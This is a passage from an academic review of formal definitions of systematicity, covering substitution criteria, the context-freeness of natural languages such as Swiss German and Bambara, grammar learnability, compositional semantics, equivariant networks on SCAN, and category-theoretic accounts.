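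To recognise such a language, a mechanism needs to store only the last *k* − 1 symbols. When *k* is 2, it needs only to associate each word with the words that may follow it. Systematicity in this sense, which even "ding dong ding dong" has, is therefore not evidence for structured symbols.

English does not have this property. "The key near the cabinets is rusty" and "The keys near the cabinets are rusty" share the word "cabinets", but exchanging the words that follow it gives the ungrammatical "The key near the cabinets are rusty". Requiring a longer shared block doesn't solve the problem. These two sentences already share three words in a row, "near the cabinets", and a speaker can always put more between the noun and its verb, as in "The key near the cabinets near the doors near the windows is rusty". For any *k*, some English sentence separates the noun from its verb by more than *k*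 words.

A strictly local description also has trouble requiring every string to contain a particular element. Rogers and Pullum demonstrate this with strings of As and Bs that must contain at least one B. English sentences similarly require a verb. "The man left" and "Pat saw the man" share the word "man", so swapping what follows it would make "The man" a complete sentence.

### What a learner of word pairs can do

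Although the criterion is false of English, a learner that uses it can pass some of Hadley's tests. Suppose a learner records every pair of adjacent words in "John loves Mary", "Mary loves Pat" and "Pat loves John". Each name has occurred both at the start of a sentence, before "loves", and at the end, after "loves". The learner therefore accepts all nine sentences of the form name, "loves", name, including six it has never seen. It thus passes a test of weak systematicity without using any categories or phrases. It also wrongly accepts "John loves Mary loves Pat", but this error does not affect whether it meets Hadley's definition.

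With more verbs, even a weak test can be too hard for this learner. If "Mary" has been an object only after "sees", the learner has never seen the pair "loves Mary", so it rejects "Pat loves Mary". Van der Velde and colleagues gave their networks tests of this kind. In "Dog sees cat", neither "dog sees" nor "sees cat" had occurred in training, although each word had occurred in its position.

The learner can sometimes meet the test for strong systematicity by accident, although a word in a new position usually has a new neighbour. Suppose the corpus contains "John knows Mary sees Bill" and "Bill is seen by Mary". "Mary" has been a subject and has followed "by", but it has never been the object of a verb. The learner still accepts "John knows Mary", because it has recorded all the pairs it needs: start–John, John–knows, knows–Mary and Mary–end. Hadley's later wording requires success with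 a variety of sentences, which makes accidental successes less important, but an experimenter still has to check for them. Brakel and Frank did so by comparing their networks with Markov models, which are probabilistic versions of this kind of learner.

Rogers and Pullum also describe mechanisms that record which blocks occur in a string, or how often each occurs up to a fixed limit. Even counting blocks does not always distinguish strings where B comes before C from strings where C comes before B, because if long runs of As surround each letter, the two orders contain the same blocks equally often. The order of two names often determines who did what to whom, so a learner limited to counting blocks would lose this information whenever the names were far enough apart.

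### Exchanging constituents of the same category

On a reading closer to Fodor and Pylyshyn's examples, we exchange whole constituents. "John" and "Mary" are both noun phrases, so we can take two copies of "John loves Mary" and exchange the subject of one for the object of the other, which gives "Mary loves Mary" and "John loves John". Exchanging the objects of these two sentences then gives "Mary loves John". All four sentences of the small grammar thus follow from one sentence and the information that both names are noun phrases.

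This reading can also handle agreement. "The key near the cabinets" is, as a whole, a singular noun phrase. If the grammar has separate categories for singular and plural noun phrases, we may replace it with "the lamp" but not with "the lamps", and the words between "key" and the verb no longer matter.

If constituents of the same category are always exchangeable, the language must be context-free. This assumes that there are finitely many categories and a limit on how many immediate parts a constituent can have.

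1. For every constituent in every grammatical tree, write down its category and the categories of its immediate parts. Each entry is a phrase-structure rule, such as VP → Vt NP. There are only finitely many different rules.
2. These rules generate every grammatical tree, since we took them from those trees.
3. They generate no other trees. Suppose the rules combine some transitive verb with some noun phrase to make a verb phrase. A grammatical tree somewhere contains a verb phrase with parts of these categories. We can replace its verb and its noun phrase with the ones we want, and the tree remains grammatical. By repeating this from the words upwards, we can assemble any tree that the rules allow.

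The rules here are context-free because the category of a constituent determines what may be inside it, whatever surrounds it. In a strictly 2-local language, by contrast, the current word determines what may follow it.

A grammarian can make the requirement easier to meet by splitting categories. "He" and "him" cannot be exchanged, so they violate the requirement if both are classed simply as pronouns, but not if each has its own category. Johnson objected that the resulting groups might have no other use in linguistics. Another objection is that splitting can let very strange languages meet the requirement. A grammar could label every noun phrase odd or even, according to its number of words, and require subject and object to match. Constituents with the same label could then always be exchanged, although no linguist expects to find such a language.

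*Curbing Feature Coding* identifies this as a general weakness of syntactic formalisms, which cannot separate natural patterns from unnatural ones hidden in the categories. It proposes limiting how a grammar assigns categories. Assigning labels that keep count of something requires powerful machinery, whereas natural category systems seem to require only inspecting each word's local context. If this is right, it would limit how finely an experimenter could divide categories to save a substitution principle.

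### Failed arguments about English

If a natural language is not context-free, no finite set of categories, however finely they are split, will make all its constituents exchangeable. *El Lenguaje Natural como Lenguaje Formal* (2017) recounts that Chomsky asked in 1956 whether natural languages are context-free, and that many linguists then tried to prove that some language was not. Pullum was for years the leading critic of these proofs. In 1982 he and Gerald Gazdar reviewed the published attempts and found mathematical errors and mistakes about the languages.

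Two further arguments that English is not context-free appeared in 1984. Pullum, in *On Two Recent Attempts to Show that English Is Not a CFL*, accepted their mathematics but rejected their claims about English. One argument, by Paul Postal and Terence Langendoen, used sentences like "Joe discussed some bourbon-lover but WHICH bourbon-lover is unknown", and held that the two compound nouns must match. Since English compounds can be extended without limit, as in "bourbon-lover-hater-hater", the language would then contain exact copies of unlimited length, which a context-free grammar cannot generate.

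Pullum replied that the nouns need not match if someone has already mentioned the second one. If a committee is about to appoint another bourbon-hater, a speaker can say that Joe nominated some bourbon-lovers, "but WHICH bourbon-hater is still unknown". The mismatch affects what "which bourbon-hater" refers back to, but the sentence is grammatical.

James Higginbotham's argument depended on phrases like "the woman such that she left". He claimed that the clause after "such that" must contain a pronoun referring back to the noun. Pullum gave counterexamples, including "one of those couples such that people always reported loving her but hating him", where neither pronoun refers to the couple.

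These disputes matter for defining systematicity because they show how much a proof about English can depend on an informal judgement. A mathematician can prove that a set of strings is not context-free, but someone must first decide which strings English contains. Pullum concluded that linguists still lacked a good theory of what belongs to syntax and what belongs to meaning.

### Swiss German and Bambara

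Better evidence came from other languages. Sangaré and Cecchetto, in *Are Languages Context-Sensitive in Their Syntax or in Their Morphology?*, list three independent studies that appeared soon after Pullum and Gazdar's review: Riny Huybregts on Dutch, Stuart Shieber on Swiss German and Christopher Culy on Bambara, a West African language. Philip Miller later argued similarly for Swedish. Pullum had seen preliminary evidence from Shieber and Culy before his 1984 article went to press, and he acknowledged in a footnote that it considerably changed the background to the dispute.

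Shieber's *Evidence Against the Context-Freeness of Natural Language* (1985) concerns subordinate clauses such as this one:

Jan säit das mer em Hans es huus hälfed aastriiche.

Word for word, this is "Jan says that we Hans the house help paint", meaning "Jan says that we help Hans paint the house". Both objects come before both verbs, and the objects are in the same order as their verbs. "Em Hans" belongs with "hälfed" (help), and "es huus" (the house) belongs with "aastriiche" (paint). Lines drawn between each object and its verb would cross, so linguists call these cross-serial dependencies.

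The case of each object depends on its verb. "Hälfed" requires the dative "em Hans", and the sentence is ungrammatical with the accusative "de Hans". Speakers can lengthen the pattern with more objects and verbs, for example to say that we let the children help Hans paint the house.

Shieber considered clauses in which *m* accusative phrases come before *n* dative phrases, followed by *m* verbs meaning "let", which take the accusative, and *n* verbs meaning "help", which take the dative. Without the fixed words around them, these phrases and verbs form the pattern *a*<sup>*m*</sup>*b*<sup>*n*</sup>*c*<sup>*m*</sup>*d*<sup>*n*</sup>. If Swiss German were context-free, the set of these clauses would be too, because the strings in a context-free language that match a regular pattern always form a context-free language.

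But the pattern is not context-free. Every sufficiently long string in a context-free language contains a short stretch with one or two pieces that we can repeat, equally often, without leaving the language. If *m* and *n* are large, a short stretch can include symbols from at most two neighbouring groups. The dative phrases separate the accusative phrases from their verbs, and the verbs meaning "let" separate the dative phrases from theirs. Repeating the pieces therefore adds phrases without their verbs, or verbs without their phrases.

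Dutch has the same crossing order, but its full noun phrases do not show their case in this way. A context-free grammar can generate *n* nouns followed by *n* verbs, but the obvious way to do this pairs the first noun with the last verb, which is wrong for Dutch. Joan Bresnan and colleagues argued in 1982 that a context-free grammar could not give such sentences a structure from which their meanings could be worked out. That is already a problem for an account of systematicity, because understanding the sentence requires knowing who does what.

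The problem in Bambara is exact copying. "Wulu" means "dog", and "wulu o wulu" means "whichever dog". The nouns on either side of "o" must be identical, so we cannot replace just one of them with another noun, even though both belong to the same category. A grammar could have a separate rule for each noun if there were finitely many, but Bambara can form new nouns without limit. "Wulunyinila" means someone who searches for dogs, "wulunyinilanyinila" means someone who searches for dog searchers, and either can occur on both sides of "o".

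Sangaré and Cecchetto confirmed in 2026 that speakers use these constructions productively. They also tested whether the copying happens inside words or between them. A pronoun cannot refer to the dog in the Bambara expression for "dog searcher", just as an English pronoun cannot refer to the dishes in "dishwasher". Question words also cannot move out of the copied expression. Sangaré and Cecchetto conclude that the pattern belongs to word formation. Someone who limited systematicity to how words combine into sentences could therefore set Bambara aside, but Dutch, Swiss German and Swedish would remain.

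### Two possible replies

Shieber's argument requires the pattern to continue without limit, because every finite language is context-free. Rogers and Pullum note that a finite language is also strictly local, with blocks one symbol longer than its longest string. No one uses a Swiss German clause with fifty verbs, so a defender of unrestricted substitution could reject the evidence by refusing to assume that sentences can grow without limit. Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted an argument from systematicity that did not need this assumption.

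However, the reply would make the criterion almost empty, because any finite list of sentences would then be context-free too. It would also require many categories, because *n* verbs that may each require either case allow 2<sup>*n*</sup> sequences of cases. A grammar with one category per sequence needs eight categories for three verbs and 32 for five. Such a grammar describes the sentences without expressing the rule that each object takes the case its verb requires.

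A more promising reply is to drop the assumption that a constituent is an unbroken stretch of words. "Em Hans" and "hälfed" could then form one constituent in two pieces. Grammars that allow such split constituents can generate the Swiss German pattern, and exchanging constituents of the same category can again be safe, provided both pieces move together. Linguists call these grammars mildly context-sensitive. According to *Subregular linguistics*, one of the best-known findings of formal grammar is that syntax needs at least this much power when we regard a language as a set of strings.

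Exchangeability therefore implies context-freeness only for ordinary trees, whose words can be read off from left to right. Fodor and Pylyshyn's examples, such as NP Vt NP, suggest trees of this kind, but their argument does not obviously require them. A theory that allows split constituents could be consistent with Shieber's evidence, but it would still have to account for Johnson's exceptions from ordinary English.

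### Learning categories from one shared context

Exchanging constituents presupposes that they are already sorted into categories. A learner that receives only sentences has to find the categories from the contexts where words occur. *Bootstrapping Structure into Language* quotes Chomsky's 1955 objection to this procedure. In any sample, no two words will have exactly the same contexts, while many words of different categories will share some context. Requiring all contexts to match is therefore "too narrow", and requiring only one is "too broad".

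Alexander Clark and Rémi Eyraud (2007), in *Polynomial Identification in the Limit of Substitutable Context-Free Languages*, studied languages where this difficulty does not arise. A language is substitutable if any two strings of one or more words, *u* and *v*, can replace each other in every sentence whenever they share a single context *l* _ *r*, meaning that *lur* and *lvr* are both sentences. One shared context is then enough evidence, because the broad test and the narrow test always give the same result.

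Clark and Eyraud proved that a learner can identify every substitutable context-free language from correct sentences alone. They used a definition of learning called "identification in the limit", in which the learner receives sentences one at a time and revises its grammar. It succeeds if it eventually reaches a correct grammar and never changes it again. Their method runs in polynomial time, so the computation does not grow exponentially with the number of sentences.

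The learner lists every string of words in its sample and groups strings that share a context. Each group becomes a category, and the ways of dividing longer strings into shorter ones become the rules. Suppose the sample contains "John left" and "Pat knows John left". Both are complete sentences, so they share the empty context, with nothing before or after them. The learner may therefore replace "John left" in the second sentence with the whole second sentence, which gives "Pat knows Pat knows John left". Repeating this step produces any depth of embedding.

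Rogers and Pullum report that strictly *k*-local languages are also identifiable in the limit if the learner is given *k*, since it can collect every block in its input. No learner can identify all strictly local languages if *k* may have any value. Strictly local learners extend a corpus by combining familiar neighbours, while Clark and Eyraud's learner does so by treating expressions as equivalent, which is closer to Hadley's idea of moving a word into a new position.

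### The leap to a new position

A learner that assumes substitutability can work out, from the sentences themselves, the list of permitted positions that Hadley's strong tests require. Suppose a corpus contains "Mary loves Pat", "John loves Pat" and "Pat loves John", but "Mary" never appears as an object. Because "Mary" and "John" share the context "_ loves Pat", the learner will conclude that "Mary" can also replace "John" in "Pat loves John", and will accept "Pat loves Mary". It can do this without being told that "Mary" is a noun or what an object is.

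This is a complete formalisation of the leap that strong systematicity demands. Unfortunately, the same reasoning also produces errors in English.

| Sentences with a shared context | Further sentence | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Mary loves Pat; John loves Pat | Pat loves John | Pat loves Mary |
| Pat saw him; Pat saw John | John left | Him left |

The two inferences have the same form, and the corpus in each row contains only correct sentences. English is therefore not substitutable, and a learner that assumes it is will accept "Him left". More correct sentences cannot fix this error while the learner keeps the assumption, because none of them contradicts "Him left".

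A more cautious learner could require the neighbouring words to match as well. "John" follows "saw" in "Pat saw John" but begins the sentence in "John left", so the learner would not make the error of transferring "him" from one place to the other. But for the same reason it would not move "Mary" from the start of a sentence to the place after "loves", which is the generalisation that Hadley wanted.

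The system in *Bootstrapping Structure into Language* instead uses a shared context to form hypotheses about constituents, then selects the best ones. A shared context is therefore evidence that later evidence may outweigh. A statistical learner could detect, for instance, that "he" often begins sentences and "him" almost never does. But the learner must then estimate the probability that "Mary" is missing from object position by chance rather than by rule, and it needs some measure of how much evidence is enough.

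Sometimes even substitutability does not license any new sentences. Van der Velde and colleagues' networks failed on "boy hears girl" in the experiment where the linking sentences were "boy sees girl", "dog hears cat", "boy follows cat" and "dog loves girl". In these sentences, "boy" and "dog" never share a context, and neither do "girl" and "cat" or any two of the verbs. Some longer strings do, such as "boy sees" and "dog loves", but exchanging them only gives sentences already on the list. Clark and Eyraud's learner would therefore also reject "boy hears girl" if it had only these four sentences. People who accept it presumably rely on other knowledge of English, such as that "boy" and "dog" are both nouns. The experiment is still a fair test of whether a network generalises as people do, but failing it does not show that the network missed something its linking sentences implied.

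### Memory as the source of systematicity

Pullum and Scholz still had to explain why systematicity seems so obviously true if no general substitution principle fits natural languages. They note that words within certain subclasses do seem to be freely interchangeable. Names of people are the clearest example, and most discussions of systematicity use them. Pullum and Scholz attribute the pattern to a limit on human memory, since people know too many words and phrases to learn separately where each one may occur.

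Suppose a speaker knows 20,000 nouns, each of which can fill ten positions. Learning each combination separately would mean learning 200,000 facts. If all the nouns belong to one class, the speaker needs to learn only 20,010, one for each noun's membership in the class and one for each position the class can fill. On this account, speakers treat "John" and "Mary" alike because they would have too much to learn if they treated every name differently.

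The explanation also suggests where exceptions should occur. A language can have special rules for a few very common words, such as "he", "him", "each", "every" and "put", because everyone hears them often enough to learn them individually. Some of Johnson's other exceptions depend on meaning or sound, and a speaker can learn those as properties of small groups of verbs, which also saves memory.

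Experiments with networks provide some support for this. Frank's networks had a larger vocabulary than van der Velde and colleagues' and generalised better. This is what one would expect if a learner forms general categories when it has too much to store separately, though his networks also differed in other ways.

But a shortage of memory explains only why learners must group words somehow, not why they group "Mary" with "John" rather than with every other four-letter word, which would save just as much memory. The groups have to match real similarities in how people use the words, and a learner needs some way of finding them. Fodor and Pylyshyn could also object that the explanation is about vocabulary, while their claim was about thought. Someone who knew only two people wouldn't need to save memory on names, but Fodor and Pylyshyn would still expect that person to be able to think both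 that John loves Mary and that Mary loves John.

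## Algebraic definitions: compositional maps, symmetry and category theory

Substitution criteria deal only with strings of words, but Fodor and Pylyshyn's claim was about understanding, so a mathematical version of it must also include meanings. One approach is to treat understanding as a function from sentences to meanings and to define systematicity by a condition on the function's form. Semanticists have taken such a condition from algebra, machine-learning researchers from the study of symmetry, and Phillips and William Wilson from category theory.

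### Compositionality as an equation

Let *m* be the function that gives each expression its meaning. Westerståhl (1998), in *On Mathematical Proofs of the Vacuity of Compositionality*, calls *m* compositional if every grammatical operation *F* has a matching operation *G* on meanings, such that

*m*(*F*(*a*₁, ..., *a*ₖ)) = *G*(*m*(*a*₁), ..., *m*(*a*ₖ))

If *F* joins a verb to its object, the meaning of "loves Mary" can depend only on the meanings of "loves" and "Mary" and the fact that they are verb and object. A function that preserves structure in this way is a homomorphism.

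Under a mild extra assumption, the equation amounts to requiring that replacing a part with another of the same meaning never changes the meaning of the whole. Westerståhl discusses an example from Jeroen Groenendijk and Martin Stokhof. "A man is walking in the park" is true in the same situations as "It isn't the case that every man isn't walking in the park", but "He whistles" naturally follows only the first. If the meaning of a sentence is just its truth conditions, the two texts formed by adding "He whistles" violate compositionality. Groenendijk and Stokhof restored compositionality by including in a sentence's meaning its effect on the sentences after it.

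Zadrozny (1994), in *From compositional to systematic semantics*, gives a simpler case by comparing two grammars for decimal numerals. One adds each new digit on the right, so 725 consists of 72 and 5, and its value is 10 × 72 + 5. The same formula works for every numeral. The other grammar adds digits on the left, so 725 consists of 7 and 25. The 7 counts for 700 here but for 70 in 75. Zadrozny proved that no polynomial in the values of the two parts gives the right result for all numerals. No other function of those values can do so either, because the grammar allows initial zeros. For example, 5 and 05 have the same value, but putting 1 in front of them gives 15 and 105.

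### Zadrozny's lookup tables

Zadrozny also proved that anyone can get around such failures by changing the meanings. For any meaning function *m* at all, there is a compositional function *μ* from which one can recover the original meanings:

*μ*(*s*·*t*) = *μ*(*s*)(*μ*(*t*)) and *μ*(*s*)(*s*) = *m*(*s*)

Here *s*·*t* is the expression formed by joining *s* and *t*. The new meaning of *s* is a lookup table with one entry for the original meaning of *s* and others for the result of combining *s* with each possible *t*. Zadrozny's example is "high seas", which means the open sea and has nothing to do with height. In the table for "high", the entry for "wall" leads to the meaning of "high wall" and the entry for "seas" leads to the meaning of "high seas", so both combinations satisfy the equation. One could even give meanings to single letters and compute the meaning of a sentence from those.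 Requiring the tables to be computable doesn't help, because a computer can produce them whenever it can list the expressions and compute *m*.

Zadrozny concluded that the usual definition of compositionality is formally vacuous. Westerståhl replied that the tables only avoid the problem, because they give every expression a different meaning and so the substitution test can never fail. Pairing each expression with its original meaning, so that *a* means ⟨*a*, *m*(*a*)⟩, achieves the same thing in one line. Kazmi and Pelletier, also in 1998, objected that the tables are not meanings in the original sense. They added that one might as well let each expression mean itself and look up the original meaning afterwards.

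Lappin and Zadrozny, in *Compositionality, Synonymy, and the Systematic Representation of Meaning*, answer that semanticists often replace simple meanings with functions. For instance, many have followed the logician Richard Montague in treating a name as standing for a set of sets instead of a person. Lappin and Zadrozny also prove that a variant of the tables gives two expressions the same new meaning if they have the same original meaning and are interchangeable everywhere. By this standard, 5 and 05 are not synonyms, and every compositional function has to distinguish them.

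Lappin and Zadrozny are right about that, and some changes of meaning are reasonable. For example, we could let a numeral's meaning include its length as well as its value. Adding the digit *d* to the left of a numeral with value *v* and length *n* then gives the value *d* × 10<sup>*n*</sup> + *v* and the length *n* + 1. This rule works for numerals that nobody has written, while a lookup table needs a separate entry for each one. Both satisfy the equation, so it does not distinguish a learner that has found a rule from one that has memorised a list, which is what matters for systematicity.

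An earlier theorem by Theo Janssen shows how much also depends on the grammar. He proved that any set of sentences a computer could list has some grammar with a compositional semantics, whatever the sentences mean. But he invents the grammar in his proof, and Westerståhl objects that compositionality is only an issue once the structure of the expressions is given. Vegner and colleagues similarly quote Partee's remark that the principle is "extremely theory-dependent". Kracht (2009) suspected that very few linguists had a clear idea of what compositionality "actually buys them".

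### Restricting the functions

Zadrozny's own remedy was to choose a class of permitted functions and call a compositional semantics "systematic" if it uses only functions from that class. For numerals, the class might be polynomials of degree one, which have the form *ax* + *by* + *c*. With the grammar that adds digits on the right, the values of 00, 01 and 10 fix *c* = 0, *b* = 1 and *a* = 10. A learner that knows the ten digits can work out 98 and every other numeral from these three examples. With the other grammar, no polynomial in the class gives the ordinary values, although one gives the values of the numerals read backwards, so that 72 means 27.

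This accounts for generalisation, but only for someone who already knows which class to use. Even the class of all polynomials is too large, because a polynomial of high enough degree can match any finite list of values. Zadrozny called the nature of systematicity "very much an open problem" and doubted that polynomials would suit most of language. In *Minimum Description Length and Compositionality*, he acknowledges that the 1994 paper gave examples of systematic semantics without a technical definition. He proposes instead to choose the simplest semantics that obeys the compositionality principle.

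A rule is simpler than a long list, but not always simpler than a short one. Goodale and Mascarenhas point out that a list is probably the most efficient way to implement a language with only four sentences. The simplest semantics for "John loves Mary" and its three variants might therefore be a list, which would not explain why anyone who understands one of the sentences understands the others.

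### Red apples and red herrings

Adjectives show that a semantics can be compositional without being systematic. Fodor and Pylyshyn explained the systematic use of adjectives by assuming that an adjective and a noun combine by conjunction, so a red apple is something that is red and is an apple. But conjunction doesn't specify which part has to be red, which is the skin for an apple but might be the flesh for a watermelon.

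One solution is to treat the meaning of "red" as a function applied to the meaning of the noun. This satisfies the equation, because the meaning of "red apple" still depends only on the meanings of "red" and "apple". But the function may return something unrelated for each noun, so someone could understand "red apple" and "watermelon" without understanding "red watermelon". To rule this out, a theory has to restrict the functions that adjectives can express, perhaps by using what people know about apples and watermelons.

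Werning gives an example where systematicity fails along with compositionality. A person may understand "A child with a red coat is distracted by an old herring" but not "A child with an old coat is distracted by a red herring", because a red herring is a misleading clue. This suggests that systematicity requires compositionality. But defining "red" by a table with a special entry for "herring" makes the phrase compositional, and people who have never met the idiom still won't understand it. Werning concludes that to predict which abilities go together, one has to know both that the language is compositional and which expressions belong to the same category.

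### Equivariance: exchanging words and meanings together

Another definition makes these categories explicit as a list of permitted exchanges. A function *f* is equivariant if, for every sentence *x* and every permitted exchange *g*,

*f*(*g*·*x*) = *g*·*f*(*x*)

Swapping words in a sentence and then interpreting it gives the same result as interpreting the original sentence and then swapping the corresponding parts of its meaning.

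SCAN, the test set in which a network translates commands into action sequences, provides an example. Let *g* swap "walk" with "jump" in commands and WALK with JUMP in action sequences, and leave "twice" unchanged. Suppose a network correctly translates "walk twice" as WALK WALK.

1. Applying *g* to the command gives "jump twice".
2. Applying *g* to the translation gives JUMP JUMP.
3. If the network is equivariant, these two results must match, so it translates "jump twice" as JUMP JUMP.

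The network needs no training on "jump twice". Swapping "John" and "Mary" similarly links the correct interpretation of "John loves Mary" to that of "Mary loves John". This comes close to what Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted, because the link follows from the form of the function.

Gordon, Lopez-Paz and colleagues (2020), in *Permutation Equivariant Models for Compositional Generalization in Language*, built networks that have this property by design. In one SCAN test, "jump" occurs in training only as a command by itself, and the network must then use it in longer commands. Ordinary recurrent networks had almost always failed this test, but the equivariant network got about 99% right. It got only about 16% right on the test with longer action sequences than any in training. The definition explains this failure, because exchanging one verb for another, or "left" for "right", never changes the length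 of an action sequence and so can't connect a short training example to a longer test example.

Akyürek and Andreas (2023), in *LexSym*, applied exchanges to the training data instead of the network. Their procedure finds suitable exchanges automatically, without a list written by the experimenter, and uses them to generate additional examples for ordinary networks. It still needs a standard for deciding from a sample which words are interchangeable. Clark and Eyraud's learner had the same difficulty with "John" and "him".

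Symmetry can also be used to look for failures of systematicity. Lake and Baroni trained a network on many small artificial languages in which invented words stood for coloured discs or for ways of rearranging them. The network's performance should not depend on which invented word stands for which colour. Goodale and Mascarenhas tested whether it was sensitive to irrelevant details of this kind and found that it failed to behave systematically.

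### What the exchanges allow

Equivariance differs from the substitution criteria because an exchange changes every occurrence of a word at once. Exchanging "John" and "Mary" turns "John loves John" into "Mary loves Mary", but never into "John loves Mary". This makes equivariance weaker in one respect, but it also lets a language satisfy equivariance without being context-free, which avoids Pullum and Scholz's dilemma. In Bambara's "wulu o wulu", an exchange replaces both nouns, so they still match.

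A network can be equivariant without understanding anything. One that responds to every command with an empty sequence is perfectly equivariant, because exchanging the symbols in an empty sequence leaves it empty. This fits what Fodor and Pylyshyn claimed, since they related one ability to another without saying that anyone had either ability. But an experimenter still has to check that the network gets some sentences right.

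Someone must also choose which words can be exchanged. If "showed" can be exchanged with "described", an equivariant network will treat "Alice described Martha the book" just as it treats "Alice showed Martha the book". Excluding this exchange requires knowing Johnson's facts about English verbs, so the list of allowed exchanges serves as a set of syntactic categories.

A symmetry can also contain part of a dictionary. If *g* exchanges "walk" with "jump" and WALK with JUMP, a network that respects this symmetry and translates "walk" correctly must also translate "jump" correctly, even if "jump" never occurs in training. The experimenter has supplied the meaning of "jump" by matching the two exchanges. As with Niklasson and van Gelder's code for s, this information should count as part of what the network received before the test.

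### Phillips and Wilson's universal constructions

Phillips and Wilson wanted to explain why systematic abilities occur together, not just define a network that has them. Fodor and Brian McLaughlin had complained that connectionist theory is "absolutely indifferent" between systematic and unsystematic networks, as *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* recounts. Aizawa made the same complaint about symbol systems.

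Phillips and Wilson (2010), in *Categorial Compositionality*, illustrate Aizawa's point with a grammar that allows John and Mary each to be lover or beloved but cannot generate "Mary loves John". The rules S → John loves NP and S → NP loves Mary, for example, would generate only the other three sentences. A theory of structured symbols needs an additional assumption to exclude this grammar. Phillips and Wilson, following Aizawa, compare such assumptions to epicycles, the extra circles astronomers added to planetary orbits to save the Earth-centred theory. An assumption is ad hoc if it is unconnected to the rest of the theory, serves only to fit the data, and has no independent confirmation.

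To avoid ad hoc assumptions, they turned to category theory, which describes mathematical structures through the relations between them. A category consists of objects, arrows between objects, and a way of composing successive arrows into a single arrow. In the simplest example, the objects are sets and the arrows are functions.

Let *A* be the set of possible lovers and *B* the set of people they might love. Suppose both sets contain just John and Mary. The product *A* × *B* is the set of four ordered pairs, together with a function *π*₁ that returns the first member of a pair and a function *π*₂ that returns the second. It is a universal construction because it meets the following condition. For any set *Z*, with any functions *f* from *Z* to *A* and *g* from *Z* to *B*, there is exactly one function *u* from *Z* to *A* × *B* such that

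*π*₁(*u*(*z*)) = *f*(*z*) and *π*₂(*u*(*z*)) = *g*(*z*)

for every *z* in *Z*. For instance, *Z* might be a set of scenes, with *f* identifying the lover in each scene and *g* the person loved. If Mary loves John in some scene, *u* must return (Mary, John).

The condition requires the set to have exactly one element for each combination. If (Mary, John) were missing, a scene in which Mary loves John would have no suitable *u*. If the set contained two copies of (John, Mary), a scene in which John loves Mary would have two suitable choices of *u*, one for each copy. The elements can take any form, including the numbers 1 to 4, as long as *π*₁ and *π*₂ recover the right people.

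Phillips and Wilson base their explanation on an adjunction, a relation between categories that here matches every pair of functions *f* and *g* with a single function *u*. They argue that if the mind's basic processes are part of adjunctions, the systematic collection of abilities is the only one a mind can have.

*Experimental evidence for compositional syntax in bird calls*, a commentary that applies the theory to great tits, describes how related abilities are either all present or all absent. Each ability in a group combines an arrow shared by the whole group with an arrow specific to that ability. Identifying the lover in "John loves Mary" and in "Mary loves John" uses the same arrow, *π*₁, on different pairs. Both abilities therefore require *π*₁, and anyone who has it has both, provided they can form each pair and compose the arrows.

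### Incomplete sets of combinations

Phillips and Wilson (2011), in *Categorial Compositionality II*, add that symbol systems need another convention, about the order of symbols. A mind could put the symbol for loving before or after the symbols for the people. Its processes work only if they are set up for the order used in its representations, but nothing in the classical theory requires the two to match.

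The same paper extends the theory to domains where only some combinations are possible. Phillips and Wilson call these domains quasi-systematic, but the term is unrelated to Hadley's grade of the same name, which concerns embedded sentences. They replace the product with a pullback, which contains only the pairs whose members agree in some respect. For example, "key" and "keys" can combine with "is" and "are" in four ways, but only "key is" and "keys are" agree in number.

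A pullback rules out some gaps. Suppose John as lover can combine with both John and Mary as beloved, and Mary as lover can combine with Mary. John as lover must then have the same label as both beloveds, and Mary as lover must have that label too, so Mary can also combine with John as beloved. No pullback therefore contains exactly the three sentences of the grammar that lacks "Mary loves John". The theory thus excludes the kind of gap that troubled Aizawa while allowing grammatical agreement.

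The universal condition still allows a different gap. If *A* contains only John and *B* contains only Mary, their product has a single pair, (John, Mary), and meets the condition. A mind that can think only that John loves Mary would then count as systematic. To rule this out, Phillips and Wilson must assume that lovers and beloveds come from the same set. Fodor and Pylyshyn's pattern NP Vt NP contains the same assumption.

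Choosing a different category does not solve the problem. *Towards a (meta-)mathematical theory of consciousness* (2024) notes that a universal construction in one category may not exist in another, and suggests adjunctions as a general way around this, but an adjunction relates categories that someone has already specified. Goodale and Mascarenhas describe the theory as upgrading the symbolic view by identifying which symbol systems must be systematic. *Categorial Compositionality III*, by contrast, rejects syntax as a foundation for cognitive science. In the example of the pairs, Goodale and Mascarenhas's description seems more accurate, because the choice of *A* and *B* plays the same role as a choice of syntactic categories.

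The theory also needs evidence that minds use universal constructions. *Categorial Compositionality III* leaves open how such processes arise in evolution or development. If systematicity is the only reason to believe in them, they are ad hoc by the standard that Phillips and Wilson apply to other theories. Failures of systematicity, such as the scientists' trouble with abstract modus tollens, could provide independent evidence. *Why Are There Failures of Systematicity?* considers the drawbacks and benefits of inducing universal constructions. If researchers could measure those drawbacks separately and predict when people would fail, the theory would have support beyond the facts it was designed to explain. Phillips and Wilson (2016), in *Systematicity and a Categorical Theory of Cognitive Architecture*, acknowledge that cognitive scientists have not agreed on an explanation.

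### One sentence under two grammars

All three definitions still need a prior grammar. A mind whose whole language is "John loves Mary" has no gap by any of them if the grammar has separate categories for subjects and objects, with one name in each. The language is compositional because the meaning of the sentence can depend on the meanings of its words. It is equivariant because neither category has two words to exchange. Its combinations also form the complete product of the sets of subjects and objects.

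If the grammar instead puts both names in one category, the mind fails the equivariance definition because it can't interpret the sentence that results from exchanging the names. It also fails the universal construction definition because three of the four pairs are missing. It still meets the definition of compositionality, which doesn't require other sentences to have a meaning. Equivariance and universal constructions specify exactly which abilities follow from a choice of categories, whereas Hadley's definitions leave this to the experimenter's judgement. Two researchers who disagree about a network can use the algebraic definitions to identify the exchange or the set on which they differ, but they need evidence from linguistics or psychology to decide who is right.

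## Measuring how far test sentences differ from training sentences

The algebraic definitions leave out training, whereas Hadley's grades compare test sentences with the sentences used to train the network. Machine-learning researchers have kept this comparison, but many now express it as a number. Li (2022), in *A Short Survey of Systematic Generalization*, lists Hadley's three levels, Niklasson and van Gelder's six, and five types of test by Dieuwke Hupkes and colleagues. More levels allow finer distinctions, but a level still doesn't show how often a word appeared in a given position during training.

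### Grading SCAN, PCFG SET and COGS

SCAN contains 20,910 commands made from 13 words. Of these, 102 are simple commands, such as "jump left twice", and the rest join two simple commands with "and" or "after" (102 + 2 × 102² = 20,910). In one test, Lake and Baroni chose the training commands at random. Vegner and colleagues suspect that such a random split tests only weak systematicity, even if the training set contains just 2% of the commands. At that size, each simple command occurs about eight times on average, so they think each has probably occurred in every possible position.

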